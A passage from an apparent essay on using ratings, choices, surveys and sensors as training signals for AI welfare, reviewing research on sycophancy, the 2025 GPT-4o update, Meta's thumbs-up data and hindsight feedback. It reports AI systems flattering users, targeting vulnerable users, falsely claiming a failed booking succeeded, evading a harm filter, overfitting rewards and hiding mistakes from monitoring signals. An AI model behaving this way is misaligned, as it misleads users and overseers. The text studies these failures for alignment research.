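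The same rule could affect what a learner concludes about the viewer's evenings. Suppose the viewer rates two hours of prank videos 7, 7, 6 and 5 at half-hour intervals, and on another evening rates a slow film with a wonderful ending 5, 5, 6 and 8. The videos have the higher average, 6.25 against 6. But if people remember an experience as the average of its best and last moments, the viewer will remember the videos as a 6 and the film as an 8. The viewer might still regret the film the next morning because it ran past midnight before an exam.

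A hedonist would want the learner to follow the ratings given at the time and account for how long each feeling lasted. Regret matters to a hedonist mainly because it is unpleasant. If the viewer enjoys the film for two hours and feels bad about it for ten minutes, the evening was probably still good. On this view, a survey the next day is useful only for estimating what the viewer felt and predicting later feelings.

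Desire theorists who count only informed or considered wants have more reason to follow the later judgement, because by then the viewer knows how the evening went. Ahmed and colleagues' findings also suggest that people regret scrolling partly because they didn't do what they had meant to do. But a judgement based on a false memory isn't well informed. The men in the cold-water experiment might have chosen differently if someone had told them that the longer trial was the shorter one plus thirty seconds of pain. A learner could show the viewer the ratings from both evenings before asking which was better.

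Objective-goods theorists would not treat any of these answers as final. They would want to know whether the viewer learned something or spent the evening with a friend. They would use feelings mainly as a clue. A system built on this theory would need other measurements, and someone would have to decide which goods to measure.

### Wanting without liking

A sensor can measure a bodily response perfectly and still reveal little about whether the person is enjoying themselves, even if it avoids the problems of scales and memory.

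The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates "wanting", the motivation to get something, from "liking", the pleasure it gives. He and his colleagues studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in parts of the brain involved in motivation. The rats stopped eating and had to be tube-fed to survive, but when experimenters put sugar water in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as healthy rats did. In another experiment, mice with unusually high dopamine levels ran faster towards a sweet reward than normal mice did but showed no more signs of enjoying it.

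If people work in a similar way, a reward based on dopamine would teach a system to offer whatever people crave, including things they have stopped enjoying. Clicks and viewing time have the same weakness, since a viewer may keep swiping because they crave another video, even after the pleasure has faded. A hedonist would therefore reject both signals as measures of welfare. Many desire theorists would too, because a craving is not the same as a considered desire, and someone can have a craving they wish would go away.

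Dopamine also shows how hard it is to infer mental states from brain activity. Caplin and Dean wanted to use it to learn what people expected, whereas Berridge thinks it drives wanting. In a 2006 paper, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack warned against inferring a mental state merely from activity in a brain region associated with it, which he called reverse inference. The inference is safe only if the region is seldom active otherwise. Using a database of brain-imaging studies, Poldrack calculated that activity in Broca's area, which textbooks link to language, would raise the probability that a person was processing language from 50% to only 69%.

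A designer who penalised a robot for activity in a person's amygdala, on the grounds that it signals fear, would run the same risk, because the amygdala also responds to pleasant or merely new things. The snack experiment by Smith, Bernheim and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing brain activity with the same people's later choices, without assuming what any region does. But the resulting model applies to people looking at snacks. Using it to judge how someone feels about a conversation would be a new inference, which the designer would have to test.

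### Reading faces

In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other researchers, who had begun with different views about emotion, reviewed the evidence on facial expressions. They found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only about 30% of the time. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache, and expressions of emotion vary with culture and situation.

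This is a problem for plans like Hibbard's, in which machines learn to recognise happiness from faces and voices. Even if it tracked every facial muscle perfectly, a system rewarded for reducing scowls would miss most anger and would penalise people for thinking hard. Its designers could add data on the person's voice and situation, which people also use to read each other, but to check the result they would still need to know what the person felt.

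Berridge also reads pleasure from faces, though in rats. He can do so with some confidence because researchers have changed the taste, the rats' hunger and their brain chemistry, and checked that the reactions change as expected. Designers could test a camera similarly by recording one person's expressions and ratings together in many situations. The camera would then replace further surveys of that person. But the system would use the ratings to interpret the expressions, so any uncertainty about the ratings' scales and timing would also apply to the camera's readings.

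### A month with a friendly chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for a gap between wanting and liking in people who talk to AI. They made five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, by adjusting its internal activity. The versions ranged from cold and formal to one that showed emotion and acted like a close friend. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation.

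The table compares the versions adjusted to be friendlier with those adjusted to be colder. All the measures except the last two use scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Friendly minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging it was, 20th conversation | +4 |
| How helpful it was, average over the month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Mood after a conversation, average over the month | +2.5 |
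| Sadness when conversations ended, average over the month | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

A system that learned from first impressions would rank the friendly chatbots much higher, while one that learned from emotional health would rank them no higher. The emotional health score combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on this score was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average benefit or harm over the month is unlikely.

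Kirk and colleagues conclude that how much people wanted a chatbot diverged from how much they liked it. They measured wanting by how sad people said they felt when conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month, particularly with the friendly versions, even as people found those versions less engaging. Across all the versions, 23.0% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and 13.8% showed the opposite pattern. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more person would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

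This is suggestive, but sadness at parting is not quite what Berridge means by wanting, since people can also feel sad because they enjoyed someone's company. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The friendly chatbots had also become only about three points less engaging by the end, and were still more engaging than the cold ones. To support the self-reports with behaviour, the researchers let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. 44% did so, but the friendly and cold versions did not differ significantly on average.

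A hedonist could count the better moods as a small benefit that faded over the month. For a desire theorist, it matters whether the chatbots satisfied an existing wish for company or created a new one. If they mostly created the wish, they resemble a mild version of Parfit's addictive drug, though they also gave some pleasure.

### Advice that people followed

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed it.

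The researchers combined ten questionnaires into a single wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal matter scored slightly lower than the hobby group, by 0.09. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. People who followed advice improved more than those who did not, but this was equally true in the hobby group. Perhaps people who act on advice tend to be doing better anyway, or give more positive answers.

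A developer who counted advice as a success whenever people followed it would conclude that the personal conversations had done more good than the chats about hobbies, but the wellbeing scores do not support that conclusion. Nor do they show that the advice was useless, because everyone in the study used a chatbot and the scores compare only two kinds of conversation. Someone who used the advice to prepare for a job interview might have got what they wanted without becoming less anxious within three weeks. A desire theorist could count that as a benefit, but a broad wellbeing score would not capture it.

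The people who followed the advice may not have done so blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. So following advice is some evidence that it seemed reasonable to the person. But people can reasonably accept advice that later makes no difference to how they feel.

### Do choices measure welfare any better?

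Defenders of the other signals can reply that the link between choices and welfare is just as contested. Benjamin and colleagues also asked many of their participants which option they would want themselves to choose, and in 28% of cases the answer differed from what they said they would choose. If their real choices matched their predictions, a system that follows choices would in those cases go against people's own view of what they should do.

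Choices have a version of the scale problem too. The logistic model assigns a much stronger preference to a viewer who picks cooking over pranks 95 times in 100 than to one who does so 73 times. But the first viewer may just be less distracted, and care no more about cooking than the second. The model has to assume how random people's choices are to calculate how strongly they prefer one option to another, because the order of their preferences is not enough to determine this.

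The reply therefore answers anyone who rejects surveys and sensors because they don't measure welfare, but then uses choices as if they did. It does not show that the other signals are any better. Gul and Pesendorfer define welfare by choice, so against them the reply is at most a reason to doubt that definition. It also does not address the argument that people are entitled to run their own lives.

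Designers who use the signals only as evidence about preferences can also accept an imperfect link to welfare. If happiness answers match what people would choose 83% of the time, they are useful, and the learner can give them less weight where they match less often. Designers who make wellbeing the target need a signal that rises when people's lives get better, and only then, even when a system is optimizing for it.

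## What happens when a system is trained to raise the signal

A signal can be a fair guide to how people are doing until developers train a system to raise it. Training then favours anything that raises the signal. The system may do this by helping people, but it may also do it by changing them or what they report. Signals can also be inaccurate even when the system has not influenced them, because people misreport what they think or operators ask them for good scores.

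### Kind ratings and solicited ones

People often misreport out of kindness. In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden studied an online marketplace where employers rate the freelancers they hire. Ratings rose over the years, which the researchers attribute to employers' reluctance to harm a freelancer's prospects. Some employers gave a worker a high public rating but told the platform in confidence that they would not hire that worker again. A system trained on the public ratings would have counted these employers as satisfied.

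People may also misreport to get their way. Suppose three housemates share a speaker that plays whichever music has the highest total rating. Two of them rate jazz 7 and pop 5, and the third rates jazz 4 and pop 6, so jazz wins by 18 to 16. If the third housemate instead reports 1 for jazz and 10 for pop, pop wins by 20 to 15.

Operators have their own reasons to want high scores. In 2008, the BBC reported on a recording in which staff at Kingston University in London urged psychology students to inflate their answers to a national survey of student satisfaction. The staff warned that a low ranking would make employers think less of the students' degrees. A chatbot company could inflate its ratings less openly by asking for them only after the chatbot solves a problem.

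Misreporting does little damage if everyone adds one star to every rating, but it does more if people overrate some options more than others. Training makes this worse because the system can learn to produce the options people overrate.

### Picking the best-rated answer

Suppose a chatbot writes many answers to a question, and the user's rating of each one is

S = W + M

where W is how much the answer really helps and M is how much it flatters. Flattery also does some harm, so the answer changes the user's true welfare by W − cM, where c is the harm done by each point of flattery. Suppose that W and M are independent, and that each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A negative M means that the answer is blunter than usual, which costs it some of its rating but does the user good.

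Across all the answers, the average rating and the average effect on welfare are both 0. Someone who compared only the averages would conclude that the ratings were perfectly accurate.

Now suppose the developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest rating. On average, its rating will be about 3.5. Benefit and flattery vary equally, so each contributes half of this, or about 1.8 points. The expected change in welfare is therefore about 1.8 − 1.8c.

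| Harm per point of flattery (c) | Change in rating | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +3.5 | +0.9 |
| 1 | +3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | +3.5 | −1.8 |

The rating rises by the same amount in each case, so a developer who sees only ratings can't tell whether the selection helped. Selection does harm when c times the variance of M is greater than the variance of W, which is 1 here. With a rating whose flattery varied half as much (a standard deviation of 0.5, so a variance of 0.25), selection would improve welfare by about 1.1 even if c were 2.

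With bell curves, picking from more answers makes the effect larger but never changes its direction. This isn't true in general. Suppose 99% of answers contain no flattery, the other 1% contain 5 points of it, and c is 2. The table compares the best-rated answer with one picked at random.

| Number of answers to pick from | Change in welfare |
|---|---|
| 2 | +0.5 |
| 5 | +0.7 |
| 20 | −0.2 |
| 100 | −5.1 |

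A set of five answers usually contains no flattering one, so the best-rated answer is the most helpful. A set of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a flattering answer almost always gets the highest rating. A developer who first tried picking the best of five would see a real improvement, and might then do serious harm by picking the best of 100. The variance of M here is only about 0.25, so the rule for bell curves would not have predicted this harm.

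*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a version of this without assuming bell curves. It defines sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief. When a developer picks the highest-reward answer out of N, each answer's chance of being picked depends on the share of answers it beats, raised to the power N − 1. If N is 100, an answer that beats half of the others has almost no chance. With N this large, sycophancy increases if answers that agree with the false belief are overrepresented among the highest-reward answers, regardless of how common they are at lower rewards.

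They obtained a similar result for training. In their model, training multiplies the odds of an answer by e (about 2.7) for each extra point of reward, and stronger training raises this factor to a higher power. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing earns one more point than correcting the user. Training raises this rate to about 40%, and training twice as strong raises it to about 65%. If the chatbot had agreed only once in 1,000 answers, the weaker training would raise the rate to about 3 in 1,000. Training therefore has much less flattery to amplify in a chatbot that is confident of the facts.

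### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed the model's use of memory and recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. But OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

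OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report training the same model without the thumbs data. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but we don't know how much. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. In these trials, the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If training has made a model better at earning approval, the model will probably do well on these measures whether or not it helps anyone. The trial was therefore weak evidence that the update was an improvement.

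Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and released the model because its other tests and the users' reactions were positive. It later called this the wrong decision. The testers may well have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, which is easy to overlook in hindsight.

### What Meta found in its thumbs-up data

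Meta has published a more detailed account of the problems with thumbs-up ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained smaller models to predict how users would respond to a message, including whether they would give it a thumbs up, but concluded that four biases made these predictors unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

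- People often skipped the rating when a character asked a clarifying question, and gave a thumbs up to the final answer. The predictor therefore favoured long answers over useful questions.
- People tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when they and the character were exchanging thanks and compliments. The predictor learned to favour flattery.
- The ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down varied between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images. The predictor could guess the rating from the type of conversation without judging the answer.
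- The predictor gave too much weight to how happy the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest message.

The second bias can arise even when people are honest. Someone who presses the button while saying good night may have enjoyed the conversation, but the learner attributes the press to the good night.

Version 12 of the model is an example of training that pushed a reward too far. Nie and colleagues measured progress partly by win rate (how often a reward model prefers the new version's answer to the old version's). Successful versions typically had win rates between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on conversations from users, but only 43.7% on conversations from Meta's internal testing. When Meta tried it on the public, engagement depth (how much people used the characters if they used them at all) fell by 2.9%, and the share of days on which people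 used them rose by just 0.05%.

Nie and colleagues do not say how much the thumbs-up predictor contributed to this failure. The main reward came from a model trained on annotators' comparisons, and they describe the problem as overfitting, meaning that training had exploited the reward model's errors on user conversations. They cite the failure as one reason for keeping the thumbs-up predictor out of reinforcement learning, though they still use it to help rank candidate answers for the training data. They also try to keep win rates below 65%.

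Picking training examples this way is also a form of selection, so it can still favour flattery, though probably less strongly. Fixing the reward model doesn't always fix the behaviour either. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from answers before scoring them, so the reward model could not favour emojis. The average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. They attribute the rise to the model imitating the style of earlier messages in the conversations.

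Meta noticed the failure of version 12 because the reward and engagement moved in different directions. But it was trying to increase engagement, so it would not have noticed a version that raised both while making people's lives worse. Version 11, for example, increased engagement depth by 18.2%, which could mean that people enjoyed it more or that they found it harder to stop.

### Answers that people like

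The selection example assumes that flattery raises ratings and does harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both assumptions in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 chatbot models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum had judged that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

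They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that challenged them. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers about 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. The effects were larger. The sycophantic reply had much the same effect on people's judgement whether its tone was warm or neutral, and whether they thought a person or an AI had written it, although they trusted it less when they thought it came from an AI.

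This is good evidence that higher ratings can go with worse judgement, but being less willing to apologise is not always bad for someone, and in the conversations about real conflicts nobody checked who was in the wrong. The experiments also compared approval with disapproval, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from flattery and how much from criticism. A chatbot that helped people think without taking sides might have been rated well and still left people willing to apologise.

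Training a model to be friendlier may make it less accurate, even when the training doesn't use ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models on conversations they had rewritten in a warmer style. Errors on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by about 12 points when the user's message expressed sadness. When they trained two of the models to be colder instead, these did about as well as before, and sometimes better. A reward that favours warmth could therefore make a chatbot less reliable for people who are unhappy, even if they rate it highly.

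*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar problems in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The study used AI models to flag conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as those in which Claude confirmed a user's theory of persecution or wrote every message the user sent to a partner. The most common severe risk, that of distorting a user's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations studied.

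In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for each of the three kinds of risk. Among conversations with signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that they felt was not really theirs.

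One explanation is that people can penalise harm only if they notice it. Someone who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, while someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may be grateful for the conversation. But the researchers often identified harmful actions by looking for expressions of regret, which would partly explain the low ratings in that group. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

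Sharma and colleagues then tested one of Anthropic's reward models, which developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a harmful reply, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to choose the best one. When it had more answers to choose from, the share of chosen answers that were harmful did not change substantially. So the reward model did not have the bias towards harmful answers that the thumbs-up ratings suggested, but it didn't make harmful answers much rarer either.

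Other data suggest that people favor agreement less strongly than these studies imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human comparisons between chatbot answers. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had the facts right.

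But the datasets differed most on moral and personal claims that the researchers judged invalid. On these claims, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one. The variance of M seems to depend on who gives the ratings and what the researchers ask them to judge. Voters on an open platform may be judging answers to questions they care about, which is closer to how people use thumbs-up buttons.

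Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models when the chatbot received a profile of the user just before the question. Flattery can therefore increase after training simply because the chatbot knows more about the user.

### Learning whom to manipulate

If a chatbot can tell users apart, training can teach it to treat them differently. Suppose that encouraging a bad habit earns a rating of +1 from 2% of users and −1 from everyone else, and that sensible advice earns the reverse. Giving everyone sensible advice earns an average rating of 0.96, and encouraging everyone earns −0.96. A chatbot that encourages the 2% and gives everyone else sensible advice earns 1.

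In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, on ratings from users played by other language models. In conversations resembling therapy, some simulated users rewarded the chatbot for supporting harmful desires, such as using drugs. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to identify and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

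In another test, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors but couldn't see what the tool had done, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The chatbot lied less, but it began to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to catch.

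*PRISM-X* (2026) compared chatbots' conversations with real people to their conversations with simulated users. The simulated users were more sycophantic than the chatbots, while the real people were less so. Simulations may therefore exaggerate how readily people reward a chatbot for agreeing with them. However, Williams and colleagues' argument holds even if only a small minority can be influenced in this way.

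Later work has tested models on real people without training them on those people's ratings. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) found manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of a model's replies about public policy when researchers explicitly steered it towards manipulation, and in 8.8% when they did not. Models can evidently produce such replies without explicit steering, so training on ratings could make these replies more common if people rate them highly.

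### Choices can be manipulated too

A system can also change what people choose, so these problems are not a reason to ignore ratings and rely on choices alone. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, users asked a chatbot whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. It was rewarded based on users' later ratings, in a set-up the researchers call unrealistic. Still, a system that treated the users' actions as evidence of their preferences would have concluded that they wanted to smoke.

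*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) presents a formal model of the problem, in which a person's reward function can change, including through the system's own actions. The person may therefore value the same event differently before and after the system has influenced them. Most models of learning assume instead that a person has one fixed reward function.

Suppose a viewer accepts 60 of every 100 documentaries that a recommender offers, but only 40 of every 100 angry political clips. If the recommender offers only clips for a month, the viewer gets used to them and then accepts 80 in 100. With 100 offers a month, a recommender that offers only documentaries gets 720 acceptances in a year. One that offers only clips gets 40 in the first month and 880 over the next eleven, or 920 in total. A system rewarded for acceptances would learn to change the viewer,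 as Hibbard's machine would have done to raise happiness.

The designers could count only what the viewer wanted at the start. This would remove the incentive to change the viewer's taste, but the recommender would get no credit for introducing opera to someone who came to love it. They could instead count what the viewer wants at the end, but this would reward the recommender for making the viewer easy to please. The paper compares eight ways of defining the right objective and finds that each may allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

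The reply shows that switching from ratings to choices doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate people. Costly choices probably offer some protection, because it's easier to get a thumbs up with a compliment than to get someone to pay for another year. Clicks and swipes probably offer less. But people lose more when a system manipulates a costly choice.

### Which signals are hardest to corrupt?

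The signals differ in who can corrupt them and how.

| Signal | How a person could misreport | How an operator could solicit a good score | How a learner could raise it without helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly choice | Buy something they don't want, at their own expense | Discounts, or a cancel button that is hard to find | Create a craving or withhold information |
| Click or viewing time | Click to influence the feed | Autoplay | Tempt people to continue |
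| Thumbs up | Press the button out of politeness | Ask after a success | Flatter, or hide mistakes |
| Survey weeks later | Exaggerate | Ask only satisfied customers | Lower expectations, or change how people remember events |
| Pulse or facial expression | Smile on purpose, or breathe slowly | Record people in pleasant surroundings | Soothe or excite people |
| Error-related potential | Look away | Test only easy tasks | Hide errors, or make them expected |

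An error-related potential (ErrP) is much harder to fake than a thumbs up. People who want to be kind to a robot can't easily stop their brains from registering its mistakes, except by not watching it.

But a learner may be able to influence a response that people can't control. A robot that loses reward for each ErrP can increase its reward by making fewer mistakes or by making them less noticeable. It might learn to move a cup carelessly only when its user is facing the other way. Ehrlich and Cheng found that some mistakes produce weaker responses than others, so a robot that could choose how to make its mistakes would have an incentive to choose the less visible way. This incentive would be stronger if its designers gave more weight to the ErrP reward.

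A learner might also suppress the response by changing what people expect. If surprise contributes to the response, a robot that often makes the same mistake may eventually provoke less of a response. A successful lie, such as the one about the booking, would produce no ErrP.

The experiments with robots so far were unlikely to reveal these problems. The Korea University studies replayed old recordings, so nothing the simulated arm did could change the responses. The Bremen robot learned from live responses, but it made all its movements in plain view. To find out whether robots learn to hide their mistakes, researchers would have to give a robot ways to hide them and then compare the errors it makes with the errors people notice.

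Training on involuntary signals also removes one of the person's defences. Someone who notices that a chatbot is flattering them can refuse to give it a thumbs up. If the reward depended on their pulse or facial expression, the flattery might still earn a reward even though they disapproved of it.

A single compliment has less influence on a delayed survey, because people have had time to see what followed. But a system that learns from what happens over weeks can also use that time to change the person. Williams and colleagues rewarded their chatbot over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, and expect manipulation over longer periods to become more effective as training methods improve.

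Combining signals may help, depending on what causes their errors. Suppose the developer in the flattery example adds a second signal, also equal to W plus an independent error with a variance of 1, and picks the best of 100 answers by the average of the two. If c is 1.5, selecting on the original rating alone reduces welfare by about 0.9. Selecting on the average improves welfare by about 0.5 if the second signal's errors are harmless noise. But if those errors come from another, equally harmful kind of manipulation, selecting on the average reduces welfare by about 1.0, slightly more than selecting on the original rating alone.

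A noisy brain decoder could therefore usefully supplement a rating that people tend to inflate, as long as the decoder's errors don't depend on what the system does. That might be true when a designer first installs the decoder. Once the system has learned which of its actions people fail to notice, the errors are no longer random, and the designer would have to measure them again.

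## Limited uses, consent and privacy

Designers can use a signal without training a system to raise it. They can use one trusted signal to estimate what the others mean, ask people for their verdict only after they have seen the consequences, or keep a signal out of training and use it to check the finished system.

| Use of the signal | Protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | Intrusive data collection; any incentive to manipulate the signal | Mistakes in people's choices go uncorrected |
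| Calibrate other signals with it | Arbitrary weights for clicks, likes and replies | A badly chosen reference signal distorts all the weights |
| Delay the question | Answers that sound good and turn out badly | Real consequences are slow, and simulated ones may be wrong |
| Keep it for an audit | A system that learns to pass the check | Repeated checks wear it out |
| Train on it directly | Neglect of what people say or feel | The system may raise the signal without helping |

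### One trusted answer

Twitter's engineers had to decide how much a click should count compared with a reply or a retweet. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, estimated this using an "anchor", a single action whose meaning they thought they knew. Their anchor was pressing "See less often" on a notification about a tweet, which they assumed users never did to notifications they valued.

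Suppose people value half of their notifications and press the button on 1% of them all. Since they never press it on the ones they value, they must press it on 2% of the others. Suppose also that they press it on only 0.1% of the notifications they replied to. If replying to an unwanted notification doesn't change the chance that they press the button, 5% of the notifications they replied to were unwanted, because 5% of 2% is 0.1%. The probability that someone valued a notification they replied to is therefore 95%.

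The calculation fails if an action makes people more likely to press the button for some other reason. Many users clicked on a tweet to find out what it was before rejecting it. If they pressed the button on 2.4% of the notifications they clicked on, the same calculation would imply that 120% of these were unwanted. The simplest model that Milli and colleagues tried had this problem, and they replaced the negative probabilities it gave for most actions with zero.

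| Action | Probability of value if actions are linked only through value | If some actions require others | If people may also click before rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watch the video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Reply | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Milli and colleagues preferred the last model because its results looked sensible. For example, every action except opting out of notifications raised the estimated probability that the user valued the tweet. Checking whether results look sensible can catch gross errors, but it can't show that the estimate of 0.93 for a reply is right. Milli and colleagues suggest comparing such estimates with survey answers. For comparison, they used notifications that Twitter had sent at random, and they had to assume that users valued none of them.

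A good anchor must carry information about value whatever else the person did, must not cause the other actions, and must mean the same thing whatever led up to it. The "favourite" button would be a poor anchor because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. "See less often" seems better, though someone might press it on a tweet they liked but had already seen.

An anchor also misses whatever people dislike without rejecting it. If someone replies angrily to a tweet but never presses the button, the model will count the reply as strong evidence of value. The later study of X found that replies fitted people's values less well than likes did. A viewer who can't stop watching at midnight is also unlikely to ask for fewer videos. If the designers instead anchored the model to a survey the next morning, it might give late-night viewing a much lower weight. They still have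 to choose which anchor to use, but calibration makes them state the assumption openly.

### Asking after the consequences

A shopper who wants a television with 8K resolution may be delighted when a chatbot says that two of the three sets have it. If the chatbot asks for a rating then, it will get a good one even if neither set has 8K resolution. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had the judge wait until after the purchase and simulated the consequences. The shopper talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, a second model works out whether the purchase meets the shopper's needs, and the judge then compares the chatbot's service with an alternative. Developers train the chatbot on these comparisons in the usual way.

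The delay matters because an immediate rating depends on what the shopper expects, and the chatbot can raise expectations by exaggerating. In Liang and colleagues' method, the simulator doesn't see the conversation, so nothing the chatbot says can improve the predicted result for the same purchase.

They tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, with 10,000 training comparisons for each. A large model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the customer and the judge. In the shopping task, buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable item scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when a suitable item was available for $1,000 scored 0.67. The table gives results for a chatbot based on a smaller model, Llama-2-7B.

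| When the judge compared the answers | Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | Purchase score |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulation by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a simulation by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, the simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied, although at least 71% of them had bought something unsuitable. Delayed feedback made them less satisfied but better off.

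Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots based on another model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people making imaginary purchases. Just after deciding, people rated the chatbot trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained on hindsight 3.69. Once they learned whether their purchases met the requirements, the immediate-feedback chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight chatbot's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% for the immediate-feedback chatbot and 23% for the hindsight one. This is good evidence that the method's benefits extend to real people, at least when an answer can be clearly right or wrong.

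In the shopping test, letting a model simulate the consequences of its own advice worked nearly as well as using the larger model, probably because the simulator's mistakes didn't depend on what the chatbot had said. But the chatbot can still exploit those mistakes by influencing what people do. Suppose leaving a job would lower someone's wellbeing by 3 points and staying would raise it by 1, but the simulator wrongly predicts a gain of 4 from leaving. The chatbot will then get a higher reward for persuading the person to leave, even if it never says anything false about the job.

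This problem is likely to be worse for personal advice than for televisions. A simulator can look up a screen's resolution, but it can only estimate how someone will feel six months after resigning. If the simulator and the chatbot are the same model, they may make the same mistakes, which nobody will notice until real people follow the advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions with many stages.

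They also prove that hindsight feedback approaches the ideal as the judge sees further ahead. Suppose each step counts 90% as much as the one before, and rewards at any step can differ by at most 1 point. Ignoring everything after step 10 could then change the comparison between two outcomes by up to 3.1 points. Looking ahead to step 50 reduces that maximum to less than 0.05. But seeing further ahead doesn't help if the simulation is wrong, and errors will tend to accumulate over 50 steps.

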